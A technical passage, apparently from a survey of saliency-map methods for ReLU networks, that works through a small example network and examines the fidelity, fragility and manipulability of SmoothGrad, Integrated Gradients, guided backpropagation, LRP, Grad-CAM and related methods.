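But the grid is a real feature of the function, as the two-by-two block shows. Smoothing replaces the slopes 1, 1, 1 and −1 with 0.5 at every pixel. If all four pixels brighten by 0.1, both maps correctly predict a rise of 0.2. If only the fourth pixel brightens by 0.1, the output falls by 0.1, but the smoothed map predicts a rise of 0.05. The smoothed map is accurate when neighbouring pixels change by the same amount, but it can get the sign wrong when a single pixel changes.

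Herdt and colleagues provide evidence that trained networks depend on this unevenness. One of their remedies averages the gradients over four shifted copies during the backward pass. Changing the forward pass to match makes the smoother gradients the network's actual gradients, but it lowers ImageNet accuracy from 73.3% to 53.3% for ResNet34 and from 76.2% to 73.0% for ResNet50. This suggests that removing the grid greatly changes the function computed by at least ResNet34.

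As another remedy, Herdt and colleagues trained smooth replacements for the downsampling layers, which kept accuracy within 0.2 percentage points. They then tested maps taken at hidden layers, using DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity at a reference input. These maps scored 2% better than the original network's when the researchers inserted the highest-ranked pixels into a blurred image, but 12% worse when they deleted those pixels from the original image. They suggest that the original network relies on fewer pixels because downsampling makes some count more than others. If so, the grid accurately reflects how much different pixels count, though it is hard to read.

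### The missing offset

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by its input. At (2, 1), the resulting shares for the logit f1 total 7, while f1 itself is 4. The total is the amount by which f1 would fall if both inputs went to zero and no unit switched, which would leave f1 at the offset, −3. But f1 is 0 at (0, 0), because h1 switches off on the way.

Srinivas and Fleuret show where the missing amount goes. In a ReLU network without constants, doubling the input doubles every unit and every output, so the products of slopes and inputs add up exactly to the output. A constant behaves like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so it can have a share of its own:

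f(x) = Σ xi · ∂f/∂xi + Σ bj · ∂f/∂bj

The first sum runs over the inputs and the second over the constants inside the network. Srinivas and Fleuret call the terms of both sums together the full-gradients. In the example network, the only non-zero constant is the −1 inside h1. At (2, 1), the slope of f1 with respect to that constant is 3, so its share is −3, and the shares add up to the output, 6 + 1 − 3 = 4. For f2, the shares are −6, 1 and 3, which add up to the output, −2.

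This accounts for the whole output, but it doesn't solve the problem of flat regions. At (0.5, 1), the shares of f1 are 0 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0 for the constant. They correctly total 1, but they don't show that raising x1 would decide the class.

The constants matter more in a practical network because every unit may have one. Batch normalisation also subtracts stored averages, which act as constants, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that these were often much larger than the explicit ones. A convolutional network applies the same constant at every position in the image, so that constant's shares of the output form a small picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad map resizes these pictures and adds them to the map of gradient times input. It also takes absolute values and rescales, so the result no longer adds up to the output. They found that this processing helped when they tested maps by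 removing pixels, but hurt when the task was to turn an 8 into a 3 by erasing the right strokes, because that task depends on the signs.

Srinivas and Fleuret's impossibility proof covers every map with one score per input feature, including FullGrad's. No such map can both let a reader recover the output and satisfy weak dependence, which means depending only on the current region's affine function. An affine function of D features has D + 1 parameters, but the map has only D scores, so two different affine functions must share a map, and they give different outputs at some input in the region.

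The counting step works only if the map varies continuously with the slopes and the constant. Without continuity, a contrived map could store two numbers in one score by interleaving their digits, which would satisfy the two conditions but be unreadable. The result still applies to the gradient and to any ordinary way of processing it.

Explaining the difference from a baseline input helps if the baseline lies in the same region, because the constant cancels. For example, from (2, 1) to (3, 1), the slope of 3 accounts for the whole rise in f1 from 4 to 7. If the baseline lies in another region, the constants generally differ and the earlier proof still applies. Networks without constants are the other exception.

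So the gradient is correct here too. It gives the slopes of an affine formula but omits the constant, and the error comes from treating the slopes as the whole formula.

### Where zero lies

Another weakness of gradient times input is that it depends on how the data encode each quantity. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0, using the same weights but adjusting constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks therefore processed every digit identically, and both reached 98.3% accuracy. Their plain gradient maps were also identical, but their maps of gradient times input differed.

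The running network allows the same experiment. Each row below describes the same input and the same classifier, with f1 equal to 4 throughout.

| Coding | Input | Gradient of f1 | Gradient times input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (6, 1) | 7 |
| Both inputs lowered by 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| x1 lowered by 2, x2 raised by 3 | (0, 4) | (3, 1) | (0, 4) | 4 |
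| x2 in units ten times larger | (2, 0.1) | (3, 10) | (6, 1) | 7 |

In the third row, the shares add up exactly to the logit, but x2 gets the whole amount. So passing the completeness check at one input doesn't prove that the shares are sensible. Kindermans and colleagues used the same freedom to choose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for a digit.

They conclude that a saliency method should be unaffected by any recoding that the network cancels out. One reply is that the product measures an effect relative to a reference point, which the recoding changes. In the digit images, zero means black under the first coding and white under the second, and the effect of turning a pixel black may differ from the effect of turning it white. This defence is fair if the caption names the reference. Otherwise the map misleads, and the sharpness of the function is not the cause, because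 the two networks give the same output for each image.

The last row shows that the plain gradient also depends on how the inputs are coded. Shifting an input doesn't change the gradient, but changing its units does, and measuring x2 in larger units ranks x2 above x1. This matters little for pixels that share one scale, but a great deal for tabular data that mixes ages with incomes.

### Small changes to the image

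Near a border between linear regions, a change in the input too small to see can produce a different map. In the running example, moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1) lowers f1 from 1.03 to 1 but changes its gradient from (3, 1) to (0, 1).

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for this effect in the classifier SqueezeNet, using 512 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly. They changed each pixel by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale and kept only changes that did not alter the predicted label. Even when the changes were random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the overlap expected by chance is about 2%. When they searched for changes that would disrupt the maps, the maps changed much more. In one case the bright area shifted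 from a truck to a cloud above it.

The result for random changes is less severe than it sounds. Ghorbani and colleagues note that these changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mostly reshuffled scores within small areas. A reader would lose little when using a map to see roughly where the network is sensitive, but would lose most of the information in individual pixels.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that deliberate, barely visible changes to a photograph can make its saliency map match that of an unrelated photograph. They altered 100 photographs for each of six saliency methods, and the manipulation worked for all six on a network called VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. They got comparable results on three other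 networks.

They explain this geometrically. The inputs that give a logit the same value form a surface, and the logit's gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the logit. In the running example network, the inputs with f1 = 1 and x2 above zero form a horizontal line up to (1, 1) and then a steeply descending one. Stepping from (0.99, 1) to (1.01, 0.97) keeps f1 at exactly 1 but turns the gradient by 72 degrees.

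For networks with a smoothed version of ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface, where β measures how sharply each unit turns on and C depends on the weights. ReLU is the limit of large β, where the bound becomes infinite. Smoothing is therefore a natural defence, and they found smoothed maps considerably harder to manipulate, though not impossible.

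The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. A unit responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so many small changes can add up to a large one if their signs are chosen to push the sum the same way. Suppose a unit has 150,528 inputs, as many as a 224 by 224 colour image has values, with equal weights whose squares add up to 1. Changing every input by 0.01 in the same direction then moves the sum by 3.9, which can easily switch the unit on or off.

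Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a similar bound for a model with a single unit. The change in its gradient is at most the product of the unit's greatest curvature, the squared length of its weight vector and the size of the change in the input. The gradient of such a model is always a multiple of the same weight vector, so the map can brighten or fade but the pixels can't change rank. Moving the bright area from a truck to a cloud takes many units with different weights. Bhusal and colleagues also report that training on deliberately perturbed images makes the maps more stable under noise but can make them less stable relative to changes in the logits.

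Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network, not the maps, because the gradient correctly measured sensitivity at a single input both before and after the change. This defends the method, but not every use of it. A doctor who chooses a biopsy site from a map needs the map to hold for the patient, not just for one exact set of pixel values. Recomputing it for a few slightly noisy copies of the scan would show whether it does.

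### Changing the network instead of the image

A developer can also alter the network instead of the images. The softmax shift changes class gradients without changing any probability for any input. Two studies show that more general changes are possible if the network only has to behave the same on realistic data.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, gave three ImageNet classifiers extra training that rewarded misleading maps as well as correct labels. Accuracy fell by around 2 percentage points. One version aimed to make maps highlight the picture's border whatever the picture showed. On 10,000 images not used in training, this succeeded 82% to 97% of the time for Grad-CAM, the method it targeted. Gradient maps at a late layer changed in 92% of cases for one network and in none for the other two.

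Extra training might have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new maps would be accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this for one altered network by removing parts of the image in the order given by different maps. Using the original map's order harmed the original and altered networks' predictions almost equally, so both networks still depended on the same parts. Using the altered map's order did less harm than removing parts at random. This comparison with random removal requires only the altered network, so a regulator could have noticed something was wrong in this case, although Heo and colleagues worry that a regulator without the original network couldn't detect the manipulation.

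Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why such changes are possible. Realistic images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines how the output changes along this surface but hardly constrains how it changes in directions that lead off the surface. They prove that for any target map, some other classifier gives the same outputs on all realistic data while its gradient map, after rescaling, matches the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D, where d is the dimension of the surface and D is the dimension of the full space. In experiments on small images, the target was shaped like the number 42. The altered networks' maps resembled it closely, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

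In a simple example, a lender's scoring formula has a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The lender adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − tax is then zero for every real applicant, so adding 1,000 times that quantity to the score changes no decision. But the gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender seem not to matter.

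Even this map describes the function correctly. The score would jump if an applicant's income rose while their tax stayed fixed. No real applicant can change that way, so the slope is accurate but irrelevant to real cases. The same problem occurs when nobody intends to deceive, because ordinary training leaves the slopes off the surface largely to chance. Anders and colleagues regard this as another source of noise in gradient maps.

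Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. In the lender example, this gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both the honest and the altered formula, so gender stands out again. For images, the method requires first estimating the surface the data lie on, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10. They describe the same task for ImageNet as expensive and challenging. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), accepts that audits based on explanations can still be useful, but concludes that there is a limit to what any method applied after training can guarantee.

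## Averaging, integrating or altering the gradient

Methods that try to improve on the plain gradient either average it over many inputs or change the backward pass. An average of gradients describes the network's average sensitivity over those inputs, which may differ from its sensitivity at the input being explained. Changing the backward pass may produce a map that is not the gradient of any function.

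### SmoothGrad and the blurred network

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes many noisy copies of an input, takes the gradient at each and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + zi)

Here f is the chosen output, and each zi is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Judging by eye, they recommended setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 samples. Each sample needs its own forward and backward pass.

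The SmoothGrad paper conjectures that gradient maps look noisy because slopes fluctuate meaninglessly over tiny distances. As evidence, it reports that when a photograph was gradually changed by an amount too small to see, the slopes for one pixel's colour channels varied widely, although the network's label stayed correct throughout. The paper allows that adding noise to the image might work by affecting some textures more than others.

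Whatever makes the pictures clearer, we can prove what the average measures. Let fσ(x) = E[f(x + z)] be a blurred copy of the network, whose output at x is the average of the original outputs at noisy copies of x. With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of this copy:

∇fσ(x) = E[∇f(x + z)]

To prove it, move input i by a small amount ε and write ei for a step of size 1 in that input. Because averages are linear,

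[fσ(x + εei) − fσ(x)]/ε = E{[f(x + z + εei) − f(x + z)]/ε}

As ε shrinks, the fraction on the right approaches the slope of f at x + z, except when x + z lands on a border between linear regions, which happens with probability zero. The fraction never exceeds the network's steepest slope, so by the dominated convergence theorem we can take the limit inside the average, which gives the identity. The proof works for any noise with a probability density. It also covers the local centroids of Walker and colleagues, which average the gradient of the summed outputs.

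In the running example network at (1.5, 1), uniform noise of plus or minus 1 spreads x1 over the range from 0.5 to 2.5. The unit h1 is on for three quarters of that range, so the average slope of f1 with respect to x1 is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, down from 3. Averaging the outputs first and then taking the slope gives the same answer. For x1 between 0 and 2, averaging turns the term 3h1, which bends sharply at x1 = 1, into the smooth curve 0.75 × x1², whose slope at 1.5 is 2.25.

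Blurring helps in flat regions. At (0.5, 1), the plain gradient gives x1 a score of zero, but SmoothGrad with the same noise gives it 0.75 because some samples cross the bend. SmoothGrad predicts some changes in f1 better than the gradient does and others worse. Lowering x1 from 1.5 to 0.5 reduces f1 by 1.5, while the gradient predicts a reduction of 3 and SmoothGrad predicts 2.25. Raising x1 from 1.5 to 2.5 increases f1 by 3, as the gradient predicts, but SmoothGrad predicts an increase of only 2.25.

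The identity requires averaging signed gradients. If a tiny ripple makes the slope alternate between 10 and −10, the signed average is zero, which is the correct slope for the blurred function. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 10, so the ripple dominates the map even though averaging was meant to remove it.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network is built. But SmoothGrad's blurred copy of that function also reflects outputs for images that can't exist. For example, half of the noise draws for a black pixel would make it darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such samples. It measures this noise by the probability that a sample falls outside the valid range, which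 was as high as 12.6% in its experiment.

### What smoothing gains and costs

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied how much a map depends on the accidents of training. Their stability error measures how much the map can change when one training example is replaced. Their fidelity error is the expected distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient. They proved upper bounds on both:

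stability error ≤ (bound for the plain gradient) × (K/σ)^(1/(1 + βc))
fidelity error ≤ Λσ√m

K and Λ depend on the network's weights, β depends on how smooth the training loss is, c depends on the size of the training steps, and m is the number of inputs. More noise lowers the first bound and raises the second. When βc is positive, the exponent in the first bound is less than 1, so doubling the noise cuts that bound by less than half.

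Bounds limit the errors but don't give their actual sizes, and the fidelity bound applies only to smooth activation functions. Even the slightest noise has a large effect close enough to a border. In the running network at x1 = 1.001, for example, uniform noise of up to 0.01 either way reduces the slope from 3 to 1.65.

Their measurements support the trade-off more directly. They trained two copies of ResNet50 on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the copies' maps for the same test images. With noise at 15% of the pixel range, structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, rose from 0.163 to 0.227. Of the 500 brightest pixels in each map, the number shared rose from roughly 57 to 109 (from 0.061 to 0.122 as a fraction of all pixels in either set), where chance would give about 5. Smoothing also moved the maps steadily away from the original gradients.

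Agreement between two networks' maps is not evidence that either map is faithful to its network, since blank maps would agree perfectly. The two copies learned from different photographs and compute different functions, so some of the disagreement between their maps may reflect real differences between the networks. Ye and Farnia therefore recommend favouring fidelity when debugging one network, and stability when using networks to discover patterns in the data.

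Mehrpanah and colleagues describe a related trade-off between the complexity and faithfulness of maps. They measure complexity by expected frequency, the average fineness of detail in a map. Their main theorem shows that when neighbouring inputs are correlated, as in images, a network whose function has sharper changes has a gradient map with more fine detail. They also prove that replacing ReLU with a smoothed version makes these changes less sharp.

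To measure faithfulness, they define an explanation gap. A method such as SmoothGrad implicitly describes a substitute for the network, and the gap is the squared difference between the gradients of the two, summed over the data. They usually can't compute the substitute, so they estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency. In their units, the gradient of a small ReLU network had an expected frequency of 0.390. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, an estimated gap of 0.104. For a network trained with smoothed activations, the unaltered gradient had an expected frequency of 0.202, and SmoothGrad lowered it only to 0.196.

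These results suggest training a smoother network when smooth maps matter, because its plain gradient is both smooth and accurate. The estimate of the gap is less convincing as a measure of faithfulness, because shifting a map doesn't change its score. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but moving the bright area from a dog to the lawn would produce no gap.

### Integrated Gradients

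Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope for input i as α goes from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the full input x. Multiplying it by the change in input i gives that input's share of the change in output. By the chain rule, f changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum of each input's slope times its change. The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), as the completeness axiom requires.

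In the running example, h1 is off for the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and on for the second half. The average slope of f1 along this line is 1.5 for x1 and 1 for x2. Multiplying these slopes by the distances 2 and 1 gives scores of (3, 1), which add up to the logit, 4. Gradient times input gave (6, 1) because it used x1's final slope of 3 for the whole line.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of its exact value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off. With only three steps, at α = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the average slope for x1 in the running example is 2 instead of 1.5, and the scores add up to 5.

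The scores depend on the baseline. Starting from (3, 0) instead of (0, 0), the scores at (2, 1) are (−3, 1), because x1 now falls from 3 to 2, which lowers f1. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal of its own, such as a black image. But any pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out the same problem with multiplying by the input. If black is coded as zero, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

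Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients by axioms instead of experiments, because they found no test that could distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. One axiom requires identical scores for networks that compute identical functions. Three others require completeness, linearity and a zero score for any input the function ignores. Only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy all four, and the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

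This uniqueness does not extend to averages over several paths, which can satisfy the same axioms and give different scores. For example, when the inputs to min(x1, x2) move from (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole increase of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley-Shubik method averages over the orders in which the inputs could change one at a time, and gives each input 0.5. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges this gap and calls preferring one of these results "somewhat subjective". Both methods give the same scores for f1 in the running network, because f1 is a sum of separate functions of x1 and x2.

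### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues on complete and linear methods apply to Integrated Gradients and to SHAP, a popular method that divides up the output by averaging over different sets of features. Suppose a user applies some rule to the score to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the input. For any such rule, they prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

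Specificity is the worst-case chance of a correct answer when the model behaves in the first way, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance when it behaves in the second. No rule based on the score can guarantee a better result than a coin flip, which gets 0.5 on both.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of models is flexible enough to change freely outside that neighbourhood, as large ReLU networks are. One can then keep the function fixed near the input and change it elsewhere to produce any desired score. For example, we can replace the term 3h1 in f1 with 3x1 − 6 × max(0, x1 − 1.5). Both terms are 0 at x1 = 0 and 3 at x1 = 2, so Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 3 either way. But the slope at x1 = 2 is 3 for the original and −3 for the replacement.

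So a positive score doesn't justify telling a loan applicant to increase that feature, and a zero score doesn't show that a model ignores a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues (2021) took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' measured survival. Under the theorem, that inference requires further assumptions about the model.

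The theorem doesn't rule out other uses of the scores. They still divide the difference between two outputs among the input features, which is valid if that is what the user wants to know. They can also suggest what to investigate. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical scores in a chemistry network despite having different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the architecture. The theorem also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is simple enough, for instance linear.

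A worst-case result might not apply to the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight data sets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked how well each method predicted whether raising the feature increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model to outputs near the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they don't show whether maps can locate larger influential areas.

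They suggest that gradients did better on tabular data because the networks trained on it had learned simpler functions. This fits a conjecture by Günther and colleagues that a function has useful local explanations at every input only if it is simple.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly when the question is well defined. Suppose the slope never exceeds 1, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

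### One framework for several methods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* sorts these methods by how they fit a simple function to the network, using the neighbourhood of inputs they cover and the loss that measures the fit. If the loss is the squared distance between the simple function's slopes and the network's, the best slopes are the average gradient over the neighbourhood. Averaging over Gaussian noise around the input gives SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Averaging along the line from a baseline to the input and multiplying by each feature's difference from the baseline gives Integrated Gradients. LIME and occlusion, which covers up parts of the input, match the network's outputs instead of its slopes.

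The maps below are for f1 at (1.5, 1), where f1 = 2.5.

| Method | Map | What the score for x1 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | Slope at the input |
| SmoothGrad, uniform noise of ±1 | (2.25, 1) | Slope of the blurred network |
| Least-squares line, same noise | (2.53, 1) | Best straight-line prediction of the outputs |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (1.5, 1) | Share of the rise from the baseline |
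| Occlusion by zero | (1.5, 1) | Fall in f1 when x1 becomes 0 |

The second and third rows use the same neighbourhood, so only the loss separates them. With Gaussian noise they would agree, because integration by parts gives

E[∇f(x + z)] = E[z × f(x + z)]/σ²

and the right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares line. The last two rows agree only because f1 has no interaction between its inputs.

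Under this framework, choosing a method means choosing which changes to the input matter. The framework also explains why a map is hard to interpret without its settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many apparent failures to choices that papers leave unstated, including the baseline, the sampling distribution and the backward rule.

### Guided backpropagation

Methods that alter the backward pass fall outside this framework. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is on. DeconvNet, an older method, passes it back only if the gradient is positive, whether or not the ReLU is on. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions, and its maps are sharp and often trace the outline of an object.

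For f1 at (2, 1), both slopes reaching the hidden units are positive, so guided backpropagation gives the true gradient, (3, 1). For f2, the slopes are −3 and 1. Guided backpropagation sets the negative slope to zero and returns (0, 1) instead of the true gradient, (−3, 1). The lost entry is the one for x1, the only input that affects the decision.

The result can also depend on how a network is built. Suppose a pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 1. One network computes −max(0, x), and another computes max(0, 1 − x) − 1. Both output −x over this range, with a slope of −1. But guided backpropagation gives 0 for the first network, because its output weight is negative, and −1 for the second. Such a saliency map can't be faithful to the network's input-output function in any of the three senses, because that function doesn't determine the map.

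In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why guided backpropagation's pictures look so good. They consider a convolutional network with one hidden layer and random weights. For each small patch of the image, the backward pass adds up the filters that responded to it, each multiplied by its weight in the class score. Filters that respond to a patch tend to resemble it, so when these weights are positive, the sum looks like the patch. The ordinary gradient includes as many negative weights as positive ones, so the resemblance cancels out. Guided backpropagation drops the negative ones. They prove that, given enough filters, it approximately reproduces the input image whichever class it is meant to explain, while the ordinary gradient looks like random noise.

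The random network has learned nothing, so its clear picture can't explain anything learned. Training changes which patches get through, and in early layers these are mainly edges. Nie and colleagues used a trained VGG-16 to compare maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The gradient maps differed far more between the two classes than the guided maps did. When a tiny perturbation made the network misclassify a panda as a busby, the gradient map changed considerably and the guided map hardly changed.

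### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the value of a logit and passes it backwards as "relevance". Its simplest rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In ReLU networks, this is equivalent to gradient times input if biases count as inputs. A common variant, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions, to produce cleaner maps of the evidence for a class.

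Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, show that the relevance this variant computes depends less and less on the class as it passes back through the layers. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. For example, suppose two units in each layer pass two thirds of their relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33 after one layer, and 0.52 and 0.48 after three. Starting with the second unit gives the same numbers in reverse. After a few more layers, the shares are nearly equal whichever unit the relevance started on.

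For a picture containing a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z⁺ rule gave nearly identical maps for the two classes on VGG-16. Researchers had used this rule to look for evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues found similar convergence in every altered backward rule they tested except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Versions of LRP that give enough weight to negative contributions avoided the convergence, but their maps were noisy again.

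*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps made with modified backpropagation show the input information the network used, not a score for each input. On this reading, the maps could be useful for seeing what passes through the early layers, but they don't explain why the network chose one class over another.

### Grad-CAM and the hidden layers

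Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small grids called channels. As Wang and colleagues set out, it weights each channel by the average slope of the class score over that channel's grid. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ wk Ak)

Ak is the activity in channel k and wk is its weight. Software then stretches the result to the size of the image. In ResNet50 the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers a 32 by 32 pixel block of a standard photograph.

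What a Grad-CAM map describes depends on the layers between the grid and the logit. ResNet50 averages each channel over its positions and applies one layer of weights. The slope is therefore the same everywhere in a channel, so averaging it loses nothing, and the totals at each position, before negative values are set to zero, add up to the logit minus its constant. If later layers treat positions differently, a channel with a slope of 2 in one corner, −2 in another and zero elsewhere gets a weight of zero and contributes nothing to the map.

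Even a complete division applies to hidden activity, not pixels. Stretching the map over the image is accurate only if each cell's activity comes from the block of image beneath it, but a cell in a late layer can draw on a much larger area. The coarse grid also makes maps from different networks look more alike than they are. In Ye and Farnia's comparison of two ResNet50 networks, the Grad-CAM maps had a structural similarity of 0.872, but the overlap of their 500 brightest pixels was only 0.110.

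### Pullbacks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, revive the idea of altering the backward pass. Their method, soft pullbacks (first called excitation pullbacks), leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the on-off switch at each ReLU in the backward pass with a number between 0 and 1. A unit with pre-ReLU input u passes back a fraction Φ(u/τ) of the gradient, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ, usually 0.6, sets the softness. Unlike guided backpropagation, the method keeps negative gradients.

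At (1.5, 1), the input to h1 is 0.5, so the fraction is 0.80 and the score for x1 is 2.39. SmoothGrad gives exactly the same score with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.6, because Φ(u/τ) is the probability that h1 stays on under that noise. Satkiewicz and colleagues justify the rule as an approximate average over nearby inputs that needs only one backward pass.

The approximation assumes that units switch independently. If two units on a path are each on half the time, and always together, the true average for the path is 0.5, but multiplying their fractions gives 0.25. The rule also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the weights and constant inside h1 by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the score for x1 from 2.39 to 3. The faithfulness of soft pullbacks to the blurred network is therefore limited by the independence assumption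 and the choice of τ.

Satkiewicz and colleagues compared pullbacks with gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using three networks, four ways of building a map and five measures. Pullbacks did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 7. One of the measures was infidelity, the squared error in predicting how the output responds to changes in the image. On ResNet50, it fell from 83.3 with gradients to 6.0 with pullbacks. Some of that improvement could come from the overall size of the scores, since a map with the right pattern but slopes that are too large also has high infidelity. Results were more mixed on correlation-based measures, which ignore overall size.

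Satkiewicz and colleagues also use pullbacks to edit images, taking several steps in the direction of the pullback and treating the total change as the map. With ten steps, these edits can draw an ostrich's neck and eyes into photographs with no ostrich. But in the ResNet50 tests, which used five steps, maps for the target class and a random class had an average similarity of 0.212, compared with 0.002 for the same procedure with gradients. They suggest that this is because the classes share visual features. The experience with guided backpropagation is a reason for some suspicion of maps that are clearer but less specific to their class, and Satkiewicz and colleagues rely partly on the maps' appearance as evidence.

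*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) instead describes the network through a chosen subset of its hidden units. Different subsets give different explanations of the same input, so a reader needs to know which units a map includes.

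## How a network's linear regions give rise to centroids

The saliency map in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* grew out of geometric work on how a network divides its input space into linear regions. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) proved that each layer divides the space as if every region had a centre and every input belonged to the region with the closest centre, by an adjusted measure of distance. These centres, or centroids, are sums of slopes, so each is also a kind of gradient map.

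### Cells around centres

The simplest way to divide a space using centres is to assign each point to the nearest one, which gives a Voronoi diagram. On a line with centres at 0 and 4, the border lies halfway between them, at 2.

A power diagram also gives each centre a weight, called its radius. It assigns a point x to the centre with the smallest value of

‖x − μ‖² − r

where μ is the centre, or centroid, r is its radius, and ‖x − μ‖ is the ordinary distance between x and μ. If the centre at 4 has a radius of 8 and the centre at 0 has a radius of 0, the border moves from 2 to 1. With a radius of 24 it moves to −1, and the centre at 0 is then inside the other centre's cell. A Voronoi centre always lies in its own cell, but a centroid in a power diagram need not.

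The borders are flat because ‖x‖² appears in every adjusted distance and cancels when we compare two of them. Each border is perpendicular to the line joining the two centroids, and changing a radius shifts the border without tilting it. Adding the same number to every radius leaves all the borders in place, so negative radii cause no problems.

### A ReLU unit as a choice between two centres

The unit h1 = max(0, x1 − 1) returns the larger of two affine functions, the constant 0 and x1 − 1. Leaky ReLU, absolute value and max-pooling also return the largest of several affine functions. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed in 2018 that any layer built from convex, piecewise-affine operations can be written as a max-affine layer, in which each unit returns one such maximum.

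To turn "largest function" into "nearest centre", write each affine function as a·x + b, with slopes a and constant b, and complete the square:

a·x + b = ½‖x‖² − ½(‖x − a‖² − r), where r = ‖a‖² + 2b

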